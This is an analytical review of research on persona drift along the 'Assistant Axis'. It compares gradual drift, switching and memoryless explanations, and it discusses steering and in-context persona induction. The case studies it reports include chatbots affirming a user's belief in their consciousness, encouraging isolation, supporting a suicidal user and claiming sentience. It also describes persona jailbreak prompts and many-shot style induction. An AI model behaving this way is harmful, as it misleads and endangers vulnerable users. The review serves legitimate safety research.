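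In three of the four kinds of message on the right, the user asks the model, more or less openly, to speak as something other than a helpful assistant. If a user asks for a rougher, more ironic voice and the model adopts it, the model has followed an instruction, so the low projection doesn't mean anything went wrong. Users who disclose emotions, as in the message about a pottery class, aren't asking for another character, but their messages also came before low projections.

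### What the latest message predicts

Lu and colleagues then tried to use each user message to predict the position of the reply that followed and the change in position since the previous reply. They had about 15,000 messages for each model under test. A small embedding model converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and they fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients, to these numbers. R², the share of the variance that the predictions account for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

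They conclude that the position depends most strongly on the latest message and not on where the model was before. This fits badly with the word "drift". The regression predicted the position well from the latest message, but predicted the change in position badly. If each message moved the persona a little from wherever it was, as gusts move a drifting boat, the regression should have predicted the change well and the position badly. The results suggest that the latest message largely determines the model's position, in which case the average sinks gradually because the users escalate gradually.

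The regression is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because it leaves out the previous position. Suppose that the previous position really has no influence. The latest message accounts for a share *s* of the variance in position, the rest is noise that differs from reply to reply, and the effects of consecutive messages have a correlation *c*. The R² for the change is then

*s*(1 − *c*)² / (2(1 − *sc*))

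With *s* = 0.65, this gives 0.33 if consecutive messages are unrelated and 0.10 if *c* = 0.55, a plausible value for messages on one topic. The change is hard to predict because it depends equally on the previous message, which the regression also leaves out. A model with no memory of its position could therefore produce both published figures.

A model with a good deal of memory could also produce these figures. In one such model, the underlying position moves only halfway from its old value towards the point set by the latest message, and each measurement includes some noise. If the correlation between messages is 0.68 for neighbours and shrinks by the same factor with each further turn, the right amount of noise gives an R² of about 0.65 for the position and 0.10 for the change. These are toy calculations, but they show that the two figures cannot distinguish a persona that follows the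 user from one that lags well behind. The figures do count against the simplest kind of accumulation, in which every message adds a fixed push.

The regression pools all four domains, so some of its success may come from differences between topics. If every coding conversation stayed at 6 and every philosophical one at 3, almost any message would be enough to predict the position, even though no message had moved it. Messages also depend on the replies before them. A user writes "You're still hedging" only after the model has hedged, so the message contains information about the model's earlier position, which the regression treats as part of the message's effect.

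Adding the previous position to the regression, and fitting it within conversations, would help. A better method is to hold the latest message constant, as an older experiment on fading system prompts did. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each under its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French". To test whether a prompt still had an effect at a given round, they went back to that round, replaced the other copy's message with a fixed question (for example, what to do in London as a tourist) and scored the new answer with a short program. Over 200 conversations with Llama 2 70B, the average score fell gradually, and the chatbot began to follow the other copy's instructions. Since the question was the same at every round, the decline must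 have come from the preceding conversation.

The same test would work on the Assistant Axis. After each turn, an experimenter could ask the same neutral question in a copy of the conversation and record the answer's projection onto the axis. If these projections fell along with those of the ordinary replies, the earlier conversation would be keeping the model away from its Assistant persona. If they stayed near the Assistant's usual value, most of the apparent drift would come from the latest message. There is already some reason to expect the earlier conversation to have an effect, because Beckmann and Butlin changed how Qwen described itself by editing only the stored activations of earlier replies in one conversation.

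Li and colleagues suspected that their chatbots' attention to the system prompt declined over a conversation. In one attention head of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the prompt was nearly constant within each reply and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. The decline therefore looks gradual when plotted by turn and abrupt when plotted by token.

Lu and colleagues gave their models no system prompt, so fading attention to one cannot explain their results. The two lines of work also use "drift" to mean different things. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), which follows the earlier work, uses "persona drift" to mean a growing divergence from an assigned role. In that sense, a model that stops playing a pirate and goes back to being the Assistant has drifted, but on the Assistant Axis it has moved towards its default.

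### Two conversations turn by turn

Individual conversations avoid the problems of averages. Lu and colleagues give several case studies in which a person or a model played a user whose behaviour might provoke worrying replies, and they plot one position for each reply. These cases show the order of events, but as illustrations they are little evidence of how often such changes happen.

One of them is the conversation in which Qwen ends up praising a user as a pioneer for believing that it is conscious. At first Qwen hedges, writing that it is not aware in the way the user is, but that it is "not just pattern matching". The user picks up on this remark and says they can feel that something else is happening. As the user keeps pushing back against the cautious answers, the projection falls. Qwen is already far from the Assistant by the time the user mentions worried relatives. When the family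 comes up again, Qwen writes of one relative that "she can't see what you see". The projection stays low through the end of the conversation.

The position fell mainly while the user and the model were still arguing about consciousness, before the most harmful replies. The early replies also look like intermediate states, since they combine a standard disclaimer with a hint that the user may be right. Beckmann and Butlin describe the same trace as a steady drift away from the Assistant. But the user presses harder at every stage, so a model whose position depended only on the latest message could have produced much the same trace.

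Beckmann and Butlin reran this conversation with activation capping, which keeps the projection from falling below a set value, but applied the cap only while Qwen was writing. The replies stayed near the Assistant, but the projections for the user's words were almost the same as in the uncapped run. They infer that on the user's tokens the axis represents something about the user rather than the character the model is playing. The projections for replies also call for some caution, since a reply that talks a lot about awakening may score low partly because of its subject. Steering experiments show, however, that the axis does more than track subject matter.

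In the second case, a simulated user in severe distress becomes attached to Llama. At first Llama is reserved and says its main goal is to provide assistance. Later it tells the user that it has never interacted with anyone like them. Anthropic, where three of the five researchers work, describes Llama as gradually taking the position of a romantic companion. The projection declines slowly over these turns. Towards the end, the user no longer wants to talk to anyone else and then alludes to suicide. Llama does not recognise an emergency and supports the idea.

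In a similar conversation, a user withdraws from other people after a traumatic experience, and Qwen promises to be a constant companion without suggesting that the user turn to anyone else. Lu and colleagues again describe a slow drift.

These traces are better evidence of gradual movement than the curves for whole domains, because they are not smoothed by averaging over conversations. In each case the tone of the replies changes in recognisable stages, from reserve to special closeness to support for something dangerous. But there are only a few conversations, and in all of them the user's situation worsens step by step. A sharper test of switching would have the user repeat roughly the same message many times. If the position then dropped suddenly, it would be hard to attribute the drop to the latest message.

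### Three ways to produce the same curve

The appendix to *The Assistant Axis* has curves for all nine pairings of a model with a simulated user, but every one of them is an average. As the earlier example of ten conversations showed, an average can decline steadily while every conversation jumps. A version with 15 turns shows that a third explanation fits such a curve as well. Suppose that 100 conversations start at 1, the Assistant's position, and that each jumps to 0 at a turn drawn evenly from turns 2 to 15. At turn *t*, the expected average is the share of conversations that have not jumped yet:

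(15 − *t*)/14

This straight line stands at 0.5 on turn 8, though no conversation is ever at 0.5.

Two different systems give the same line when positions are averaged over conversations. In the first, the position in every conversation falls by 1/14 per turn. In the second, the position at each turn is either 1 or 0, depending only on the latest message, and messages that lead to 0 become more common as the conversation goes on. The table compares the three.

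| | Gradual drift | A single switch | No memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position at turn 8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation between conversations at turn 8 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Largest fall between two turns | 0.07 | 1 | 1 |
| Average number of returns from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.9 |

A histogram of the positions at turn 8 would distinguish drift, which produces a single peak, from a single lasting switch and a system with no memory, but it could not tell those two apart. A plot of individual trajectories would, because a lasting switch appears as one fall, while a memoryless system moves up and down several times.

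Real data would be less clear, because replies vary even when the persona does not. If half the conversations are in each state and the positions within a state follow a normal distribution, the histogram has two peaks only when the gap between the states is more than twice the standard deviation within them. With more noise, the two states form one broad peak. Aligning the conversations at their largest falls would show a sharp drop even in pure drift, because the largest of 14 noisy steps is always rather large. To be evidence of switching, the drop would have to be steeper than the one that the same procedure finds in simulated drift with the same amount of noise.

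The average can also fall when no conversation moves. Suppose 50 conversations stay at 1 and 50 at 0, and 40 of the first group end before turn 10. The average of those that remain is then 10/60, or 0.17, down from 0.5 at the start. Lu and colleagues averaged only over the conversations that reached each turn, so their curves could include this effect. It is probably not large, because they told the simulated users to end a conversation only as a last resort. Averaging only over the conversations that lasted all 15 turns would remove it.

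These checks need only the projections the experiment has already produced. Lu and colleagues have published their code and the full transcripts of the case studies, so other researchers can trace at least those conversations token by token.

### Real users and newer models

The simulated users may have exaggerated the movement. Their instructions described their purpose as "evoking interesting persona behavior in your conversation partner". They also had to write like a person, keep most messages to two sentences or fewer, use few pleasantries, and find something related to discuss if a thread ended. A user with these instructions has a reason to keep pressing a chatbot that hedges, when many people would change the subject or leave. The agreement between Kimi K2, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 does not rule this out, because all three worked from the same prompt.

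But that prompt was the same in every domain, so it can't by itself explain why therapy-like conversations moved away and coding conversations did not. The difference between domains is therefore more trustworthy than the distance moved within any one domain. People on the research team read the transcripts to check that they sounded natural, but Lu and colleagues say that the simulations probably do not represent human conversations fully realistically, and suggest repeating the study with people.

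Logs from real users show that chatbots produce this kind of text outside the laboratory. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages, and in a sample its labels matched the majority of human raters 77.9 per cent of the time. The chatbots claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2 per cent of their messages.

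The user's latest message also mattered in these logs. In the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely to express it too and 3.9 times more likely to present itself as sentient. This agrees with the finding that the latest message predicts the reply, but it fits equally well with a slower process in which each side encourages the other. Moore and colleagues had no access to activations, so they could not measure the chatbot's position in activation space. Their participants also came forward because something had gone wrong, so the logs cannot be used to estimate how often that happens among users in general.

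The logs also suggest that simulations of 15 turns are too short for the worst cases. The median conversation had 14 messages, or about seven exchanges, but the mean was about 82, so some were far longer. After a message claiming sentience, the rest of the conversation tended to be over 50 per cent longer than after other messages, and after a message of romantic interest it tended to be more than twice as long. Moore and colleagues leave open whether these messages prolong the conversation or result from heavy use. In either case, a turn-by-turn average over real users would have the selection effect in the example above, because conversations in which the model had left the Assistant persona would make up a growing share of those still running.

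*DelusionEval* (2026) tests current chatbots on real conversation histories, instead of using simulated users or only analysing old logs. The 589 histories, with 12,591 turns in total, come from 18 people who reported delusional spirals. Given these histories, the chatbots still behave in the ways associated with such spirals. Because every chatbot receives the same histories, differences in their behaviour cannot come from what the user said. The method shows how a model behaves once a conversation has reached a certain point, but not how that model would have got there.

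The three models in the conversation experiment also differ from many in current use. They are dense, so every token passes through all of their parameters, whereas a mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of them. None of the three wrote out its reasoning before answering. In tests of text alone, *ContextEcho* (2026) found both strong and weak drifters among models with and without reasoning, so reasoning alone does not determine how much a model drifts.

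*Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) studies a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. It builds directions for personas such as a strategic planner and an arbiter, and tracks the activations along them throughout a response. In one example, steering towards the arbiter in the fourth paragraph made the model commit to a solution and stop reasoning. These personas are closer to styles of thinking than to characters, and the measurements cover only single responses. They still matter for anyone repeating the conversation experiment on such a model, because one average per turn would mix the reasoning with the answer, and a long stretch of reasoning could hide a change of persona in a short reply.

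*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) shows human participants trait scores computed from a model's activations, updated after every turn, with a panel for the history of each trait. It studies how well people understand a chatbot's changing behaviour, but the same kind of record would provide the individual trajectories that the published averages don't show.

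A new extraction closely reproduced the axis, at least in English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) rebuilt it for Qwen 3 32B from only 30 roles and 50 questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, about as high as the 0.969 between two of the paper's own runs. The paper did not repeat the conversations, but it built an axis in each of 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish down to 0.378 for Swahili. This was partly because measurements were noisier in languages with little text online, though two separate Swahili runs still had a similarity of 0.886 with each other.

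Yoo and colleagues also projected Qwen's ordinary, unprompted replies in each language onto the English axis. English replies scored highest, and languages with less text online tended to score lower. If a user switched from English to Swahili halfway through a conversation, the projection could therefore drop suddenly even though Qwen was still speaking as its default Assistant.

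## What happens when context or steering is increased step by step

In a conversation, each user message depends partly on the model's earlier replies, so an experimenter cannot fully control how hard the user pushes the model. Researchers avoid this problem by setting the number of persona examples or the amount of steering themselves and raising it in small steps. Behaviour often changes sharply within a narrow range of these steps, as expected if the model switches between discrete states, but researchers can also predict where the change will happen using a formula without separate states.

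### Yes-or-no questions on five personas

The formula comes from *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, by Eric Bigelow, Daniel Wurgaft and colleagues. They asked Llama 3.1 8B whether it would say a given statement, for example one about doing whatever it takes to get what one wants. They used 1,000 such questions for each of five personas: a psychopath, a Machiavellian, a narcissist, a moral nihilist and someone who believes life has no meaning. The answer that fits the persona is yes for half of the statements and no for the other half, so a model cannot imitate the persona just by agreeing.

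Before the final question, the researchers gave Llama between 0 and 128 exchanges in which every answer matched the persona, much as in a many-shot jailbreak. They recorded the probabilities that Llama assigned to "Yes" and "No" instead of sampling an answer. At each of 25 context lengths, they averaged the results over 100 random sequences of examples.

They also steered Llama at layer 12, where steering had the largest effect, along the difference between its average activations for matching and non-matching answers. A positive strength *m* pushes the model towards the persona, and a negative one pushes it away.

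As the number of examples grew, the probability of a matching answer rose slowly, then quickly, and then levelled off. Positive steering made the rapid rise happen after fewer examples, and negative steering made it happen after more.

### From Bayes' rule to a formula

To explain these curves, the paper treats the model as weighing a persona *c* against its absence *c*′. If *x* stands for the examples in the context, Bayes' rule gives the odds of the persona as

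P(*c* | *x*) / P(*c*′ | *x*) = [P(*c*) / P(*c*′)] × [P(*x* | *c*) / P(*x* | *c*′)]

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The persona's log-odds equal *b*, their value before any examples, plus a term for how much more likely the examples are with the persona than without it.

If every example carried the same weight, this second term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. But earlier experiments had shown diminishing returns, so in the paper's model the *n*th example adds evidence in proportion to 1/*n*^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Over *N* examples, this adds up to about γ*N*^(1−α), where γ sets the overall weight of the evidence. The researchers added this discount to match how models behave, although Bayes' rule does not require it.

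For steering, the paper assumes that the model reads the persona from its activation *h* in a linear way, so that the log-odds contain the product ⟨*h*, *w*⟩ for some direction *w*. Steering replaces *h* with *h* + *m**d*, which adds *m*⟨*d*, *w*⟩ whatever the context says. With *a* for ⟨*d*, *w*⟩, the full formula is

log-odds = *a**m* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α)

and the probability of a matching answer is

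P = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

This final form is the one to use, because an earlier equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which would make examples of a persona lower its probability. The steering term is the same for every context, so the paper interprets steering as a change in the model's prior belief and examples as evidence.

The persona becomes more likely than not when the log-odds pass zero. Solving for *N* gives the crossover point:

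*N**(*m*) = [−(*a**m* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies as long as *am* + *b* is negative. Otherwise, the persona already has a probability of at least one half before the first example.

### A sharp turn from a smooth sum

Suppose *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so the log-odds without steering are √*N* − 6. The table compares this case with one in which steering adds 2 to the log-odds.

| Examples | Log-odds without steering | Probability without steering | Probability with steering worth +2 |
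|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 16 | −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 64 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.98 | 0.998 |

The probability reaches 50 per cent, the crossover point, after 36 examples without steering and after 16 with it. When the context contains no examples, steering has almost no visible effect, raising the probability only from 0.2 to 2 per cent. After 36 examples, the same steering raises it from 50 to 88 per cent. Someone who tested the steering only on an empty context might therefore conclude that it was harmless.

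How sudden the change looks also depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. Doubling the number of examples from 25 to 50 raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.74, which looks abrupt on an axis where each step is a doubling. The rise looks more gradual on a linear axis, because each example adds at most about two percentage points.

Nothing in this system resembles an attractor. The formula gives exactly one value of the log-odds for each combination of *N* and *m*, and a small change in *N* or *m* changes that value only slightly. The steep curve therefore does not show that the model has two stable characters. These experiments also could not have detected hysteresis, because every measurement started from a fresh context.

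### How well the formula fits

The researchers fitted *a*, *b*, γ and α separately for each persona and tested the formula on steering strengths left out of the fit. The predicted and observed probabilities had an average correlation of 0.98, and the crossover points had a correlation of 0.97. Results were similar for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, although the correlation for Qwen's crossover points was lower, at 0.91.

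The crossover points are a harder test than the averaged probabilities, many of which lie close to 0 or 1, where almost any S-shaped curve would fit. The researchers held out steering strengths but not context lengths, so their results support the steering term more strongly than the exact form of the evidence term.

The formula also worked for Llama 3.1 70B, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was lower, at 0.87, for traits that were likely from the start, such as an interest in science. This larger model began to match a persona after only a few examples. The log-odds may still change smoothly with the dose in such a model, but if three or four messages are enough to raise them above zero, a user would see something close to a switch.

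The most important limit is that the formula describes averages. The paper notes that it fits them better than it fits the raw data. Suppose that, for each sequence of examples, the probability jumps from 0 to 1 in a single step when √*N* passes a threshold, and that the threshold varies between sequences according to a logistic distribution (a bell-shaped curve) with mean 6 and scale 1. The share of sequences that have jumped by *N* examples is then

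1 / (1 + e^(−(√*N* − 6)))

which is exactly the curve without steering in the table. Even a perfect fit to the averages could not distinguish this population of abrupt switches from a gradual change in every sequence.

As with the simulated conversations, a histogram of the individual results at the crossover could distinguish the two. All the results would need to come from the same final question, because a persona's more extreme statements may cross over later than its milder ones.

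### Several personas, read from activations

*Belief Dynamics* infers the model's belief from its answers. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (Yan, Yang and Zhong, 2026) measures it in the activations and extends the work to more than two alternatives. The researchers started with small models trained on simple data, such as rolls of one of three biased dice. Part of each activation was close to a weighted average of three vectors, one per die, and the weights followed the probabilities that Bayes' rule assigns to the dice. When the researchers changed the weights directly, the model's predictions moved towards the corresponding mixture.

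An intermediate activation in these models represents uncertainty about which die produced the rolls. If the same holds for personas, an activation halfway between those of two characters need not represent a character with intermediate traits. It could instead represent uncertainty between the two, which the next words the model generates could resolve.

To test personas, Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B a list of first-person statements from a psychopathic, science-loving or agreeable speaker, then asked for another statement. They built a vector for each persona from separate lists of 128 statements and expressed each new activation as a weighted combination of the three vectors, with weights summing to 1. The table gives the results for lists of psychopathic statements. Its last column shows the share of the variation in activations that the three vectors account for.

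| Statements | Weight on psychopathy | Weight on interest in science | Weight on agreeableness | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| 128 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.07 | 0.72 |

The two ends of this path are not very informative, because the weights must be equal when the list is empty, and a list of 128 statements should land near a vector built from other lists of 128. The values in between are more informative, and they rise steadily. They are averages over only three sequences, so they are less likely to hide jumps than an average over 100. But the three vectors account for little of the variation in short lists, so the weights don't capture most of what changes in the activation.

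Mixed lists test more directly for intermediate states. Yan and colleagues combined psychopathic and science-loving statements in lists of 32, with the psychopathic share ranging from none to all. The weight on psychopathy rose almost linearly with this share (correlation 0.985). An activation drawn to one of two attractors should instead have stayed near one persona and then jumped to the other as the share grew.

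However, these measurements come from layer 6 of 32, and a similar pattern appears in Qwen 2.5 7B after a single layer. Yan and colleagues point out that one attention layer is enough to compute a summary of the statements. An evenly mixed list would then produce an intermediate activation, whatever character the model later adopted. The result shows that the model represents mixed evidence in a graded way, but later layers could still turn that into an abrupt change.

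Yan and colleagues also repeated the yes-or-no experiment with five personas and took measurements at later layers. At Llama's last layer, the weight on the persona in the context rose from 0.20 to about 0.7. The correlation between this weight and the log-odds of a matching answer was 0.92 for Llama and 0.97 for Qwen. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that rise with the number of examples will tend to correlate.

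At layer 12, activations for different questions converged on the same psychopathic endpoint. At the last layer, they formed two groups because some questions called for "Yes" and others for "No". A researcher who looked only at the last layer might mistake one character's different answers for two separate characters.

### Steering away from the Assistant

Characters that speak freely are much more complex than personas that only answer yes or no. Lu and colleagues tested such characters by steering their three models away from the Assistant in steps. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer and researcher, because an unsteered model usually takes on such a role while still describing itself as an AI. They paired each role with four system prompts and five questions about the speaker, such as "Who are you?", for 1,000 combinations. At each steering strength, another language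 model classified the speaker as the Assistant, a human, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it named its developer, Alibaba. With some steering, it said that it was born in São Paulo. The share of such answers grew with the steering strength in all three models, but the new characters differed:

| Model | Character under moderate steering | Character under extreme steering |
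|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Human or nonhuman, about equally often | Mystical and theatrical |
| Gemma 2 27B | Mostly nonhuman, rarely human | Mystical and theatrical |
| Qwen 3 32B | Mostly human, with invented life experience | Often still human |

The persona a model adopts at the far end of the axis from the Assistant therefore depends on the model, so a monitor calibrated on the human personas Qwen invents might work poorly on Gemma.

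With more than two alternatives, the belief formula can produce the same succession of characters seen in Llama and Gemma, so the succession doesn't prove that these models pass from one stable state to another. For example, suppose the log-odds relative to the Assistant are −2 + *s* for a human character and −8 + 2*s* for a mystical character, where *s* is the strength of the push away from the Assistant. Each character's probability is then the exponential of its log-odds (0 for the Assistant) divided by the sum of all three exponentials.

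| Push away from the Assistant | Assistant | Human | Mystical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Three characters dominate in turn, although every log-odds value changes linearly. The human character's probability rises and then falls because the mystical character starts further behind but gains faster. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) prove that the probability of most single words in a simplified language model similarly rises to a peak and then falls as steering increases. They also observed these peaks in real models.

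The shares that Lu and colleagues report also combine 50 roles, so they could hide abrupt changes in individual roles.

The formula can also help to explain why steering changed the success of jailbreaks more in one direction than the other. Lu and colleagues used prompts that assign a persona likely to comply with harmful requests, and these succeeded 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies substantially, while steering away increased them only slightly. At a success rate of 88.5 per cent, the log-odds are about 2. Subtracting 2 from the log-odds lowers the rate to about 51 per cent, but adding the same amount raises it only to about 98 per cent.

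Steering can also produce a sharp change in behaviour without any change of persona. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) trained a direction on the Assistant's preferences between tasks and used it to steer a model under six different persona prompts. As the steering moved from against a task to in favour of it, the average probability of choosing that task rose from about 0.05 to 0.95. The persona prompt stayed the same throughout, so this curve measures a change of choice rather than of character.

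### Why a push does not always add the same amount

In the belief formula, a given amount of steering adds the same number to the log-odds in every context. An apparent exception comes from the preference experiment, where the same direction seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian one more contrarian on open-ended prompts. The effect also depends on where the steering is applied. Danilov and colleagues found features that could bring the Assistant back after Gemma had begun to play a role, but only if the steering covered at least part of a later user message.

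The formula fails when steering is very strong. In *Belief Dynamics*, very large strengths moved the probability of a matching answer to about 0.5, which is chance level, even after many examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found a similar reversal when they steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. The target behaviour usually strengthened at first and then weakened, while the coherence of the replies fell throughout. A model that has stopped producing sensible text at high strengths can therefore look as if it has departed from the character.

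Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain what happens when steering adds a very large multiple of a vector. The vector outweighs everything else in the activation, and because language models rescale their activations before computing the next word, only the vector's direction remains. The output then no longer depends on the prompt. Llama and Gemma may have moved part of the way towards this limit when they gave mystical answers in so many different roles. If so, the mystical voice reflects the steering vector more than a character that either model would settle into during a conversation.

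The theory predicts that, at moderate steering strengths, the frequency of the target concept rises along an S-shaped curve, and tests on eleven models mostly matched this prediction. It also predicts that steering makes the model worse at predicting text, by an amount that grows with the square of the strength when the strength is small.

Steering is also a poor substitute for context when the target is a full character. Bas and Novak scored how strongly replies showed each target on a scale from 0 to 100. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and a simple instruction 87.9. For recognisable characters such as pirates, steering scored 67.1 and the instruction 88.7. An experiment that replaces a conversation with a steering vector may therefore miss much of the character.

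The path steering takes through activation space can also cause a jump in the model's output. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Its activations for the seven days lie on a loop, in the order of the week. Moving an activation around the loop changed the answer smoothly from one day to the next. Moving it in a straight line through the middle of the loop, as ordinary steering does, made the answer jump between days that are not neighbours. Near the midpoint of the line, unrelated words were sometimes more likely than any day.

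The days of the week are much simpler than personas. Still, if a model's persona switches suddenly under ordinary straight-line steering, researchers should check whether a curved path between the same two points produces the same jump, because the change could be gradual along a different path.

### From example lists to ordinary text

The examples in *Belief Dynamics* all push the model in the same direction, whereas a user may flatter a chatbot, change the subject and then return to the flattery. *Stories in Space*, a follow-up by Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), uses natural stories instead of lists. After each sentence, the researchers asked a model to rate how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. In one story, the happiness rating fell when the hero dropped into a hole and recovered after a rescue. Simple linear readouts of the activations predicted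 these ratings well.

The paths through the space of ratings were smooth but often reversed direction, so evidence in ordinary text does not simply accumulate. The smoothness should be interpreted with caution because each rating is an average weighted by the model's probabilities, and an average of 5 out of 10 could mean that the model gives 5 the highest probability or that it splits its probability between 0 and 10. The ratings also describe the story rather than the model's own character, and a model can recognise that a story has become sad without adopting a sad persona.

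No experiment of this kind has yet followed a persona through a natural conversation while controlling the amount of context or steering. The example lists also leave out feedback from a model's own replies, because the researchers wrote the assistant's earlier answers themselves. The model therefore never had to continue from an unlikely reply it had sampled.

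## Whether a changed character persists or returns

The experiments with example lists could not show what happens once the push away from the Assistant stops, which is the sharpest test of the two hypotheses. If the model's character depends only on its context, it should return to the Assistant when the earlier context is restored. If the model has two stable characters, it should stay in the new one until something pushes it back (hysteresis). This is difficult to test because the model's own replies stay in the conversation, so the earlier context is never quite restored.

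### Raising the push and lowering it again

In an ideal experiment, researchers would steer a model away from the Assistant in small steps and then back through the same steps, all in one conversation. At each step, they would repeat the same neutral questions until the answers stopped changing, then score them. If the model settles into only one state at each steering strength, the scores on the way out and back would form a single curve. If two characters are stable over some range of steering strengths, the scores would form a loop, because within that range the model would still be the Assistant on the way out and still be the other character on the way back.

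The waiting matters because a system that only responds slowly also produces a loop. In the drift equation, d*x*/d*t* = *u* − *x*, the position trails a push that changes at a steady rate *r* by *r* in both directions, so the two curves lie 2*r* apart. Halving the rate halves the gap. In the switch equation, the two positions at *u* = 0 stay close to 1 and −1 however slowly the push changes. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) shows how large a loop from delay can be. It gave an agent an explicit emotional state and measured the area between the state's decline and its recovery. The area was zero for an agent without such a state, 4.36 for one with simple persistence and 21.19 for one with strong momentum. A loop is therefore evidence of two stable characters only if it doesn't shrink toward zero as the push changes more slowly.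 If the push changes too slowly, however, random variation may move the system from one state to the other early, a problem that *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes for small populations.

When the push in a conversation rises and then falls, the fall also comes after more text than the rise, and the extra text could itself affect the persona. A training experiment in *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) has a similar problem. Models trained for 200 steps at one setting scored 0.29 on logic, while models that first trained for 200 steps at twice that setting scored −0.12. The second group trained for twice as long, which could explain the difference. The matching control for a conversation would be an equally long conversation in which the push never rose.

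Even a loop that passed these checks would not show what kept the persona in place. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, and layer basins act only within a single forward pass. Anything that outlasts the push must therefore be in the text or in the stored activations for that text.

The text alone can be enough. Suppose that the log-odds of an out-of-character reply are

*u* + *w*(2*p* − 1)

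where *u* is the push, *p* is the share of recent replies that were out of character, and *w* is the weight that the model gives to them. If *p* covers many replies, it settles where the next reply is out of character with probability *p*. With *w* = 1 and no push, this happens only at 50 per cent. With *w* = 3, it settles at about 7 or 93 per cent, depending on where it starts, and a conversation in the upper state returns only once *u* falls below about −0.42. The model in this example responds smoothly to everything it reads, yet the conversation has two stable states.

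To check for this, the experimenter could repeat the return path after replacing the out-of-character replies with the Assistant's answers to the same questions. If the loop disappeared, the out-of-character replies had been keeping the persona in place.

### The argument for persona regions

Beckmann and Butlin argue that such stable states exist and name three candidates for what they call "sticky" regions: the Assistant, an "evil" persona and Aura. Aura is the philosopher David Chalmers's name for the apparently conscious entity that some users believe they have discovered in a chatbot.

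They point out that post-training favours the Assistant persona and that a model leaves it only under pressure from the conversation. But a model that stays in the persona without pressure may not resist leaving it, just as a ball at rest may be on a flat table or at the bottom of a bowl. Testing for resistance requires pushing the model away from the persona and checking whether it returns.

The evidence that the evil persona is easy to reach comes from fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset. Models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad examples, such as harmful medical advice and dangerous sports tips, shift in similar directions in activation space. Beckmann and Butlin cite a study as evidence that the persona is also hard to leave. They describe the study as showing that a model is difficult to steer back once a conversation has taken it there.

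*In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, reports that Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time after reading about six harmless biographical facts about him, written as questions and first-person answers. Its alignment score on unrelated questions fell from about 92 out of 100 to about 53. The researchers did not test whether this change persisted. They tried to reverse the persona only in versions of GPT-4.1 that they had fine-tuned on such facts, by filling the context with ordinary AI answers, for example that an AI has no body and so wears no glasses. These answers closed 68 per cent of the gap in alignment when the model had been trained for two passes through the data, but only 14 per cent when it had been trained for five.

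A persona can become harder to reverse in this way without being sticky. More training may simply have made the persona more likely to begin with. Before the ordinary answers, the two versions identified as Hitler 71 and 99 per cent of the time, or log-odds of about 0.9 and 4.6. Evidence that subtracts 3 from both log-odds would lower the first figure to 11 per cent but the second only to 83 per cent.

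Another of their experiments suggests that a model can easily leave a persona it picked up from context. The researchers mixed tagged facts about Hitler with untagged answers from an ordinary AI. The model answered as Hitler almost every time when the new question had tags, and stayed closer to the Assistant when it had none. Everything before the question was the same, so the tags on the question largely determined which persona answered. However, the researchers asked each question in a separate conversation, so the model never had to leave a persona it had just been speaking as.

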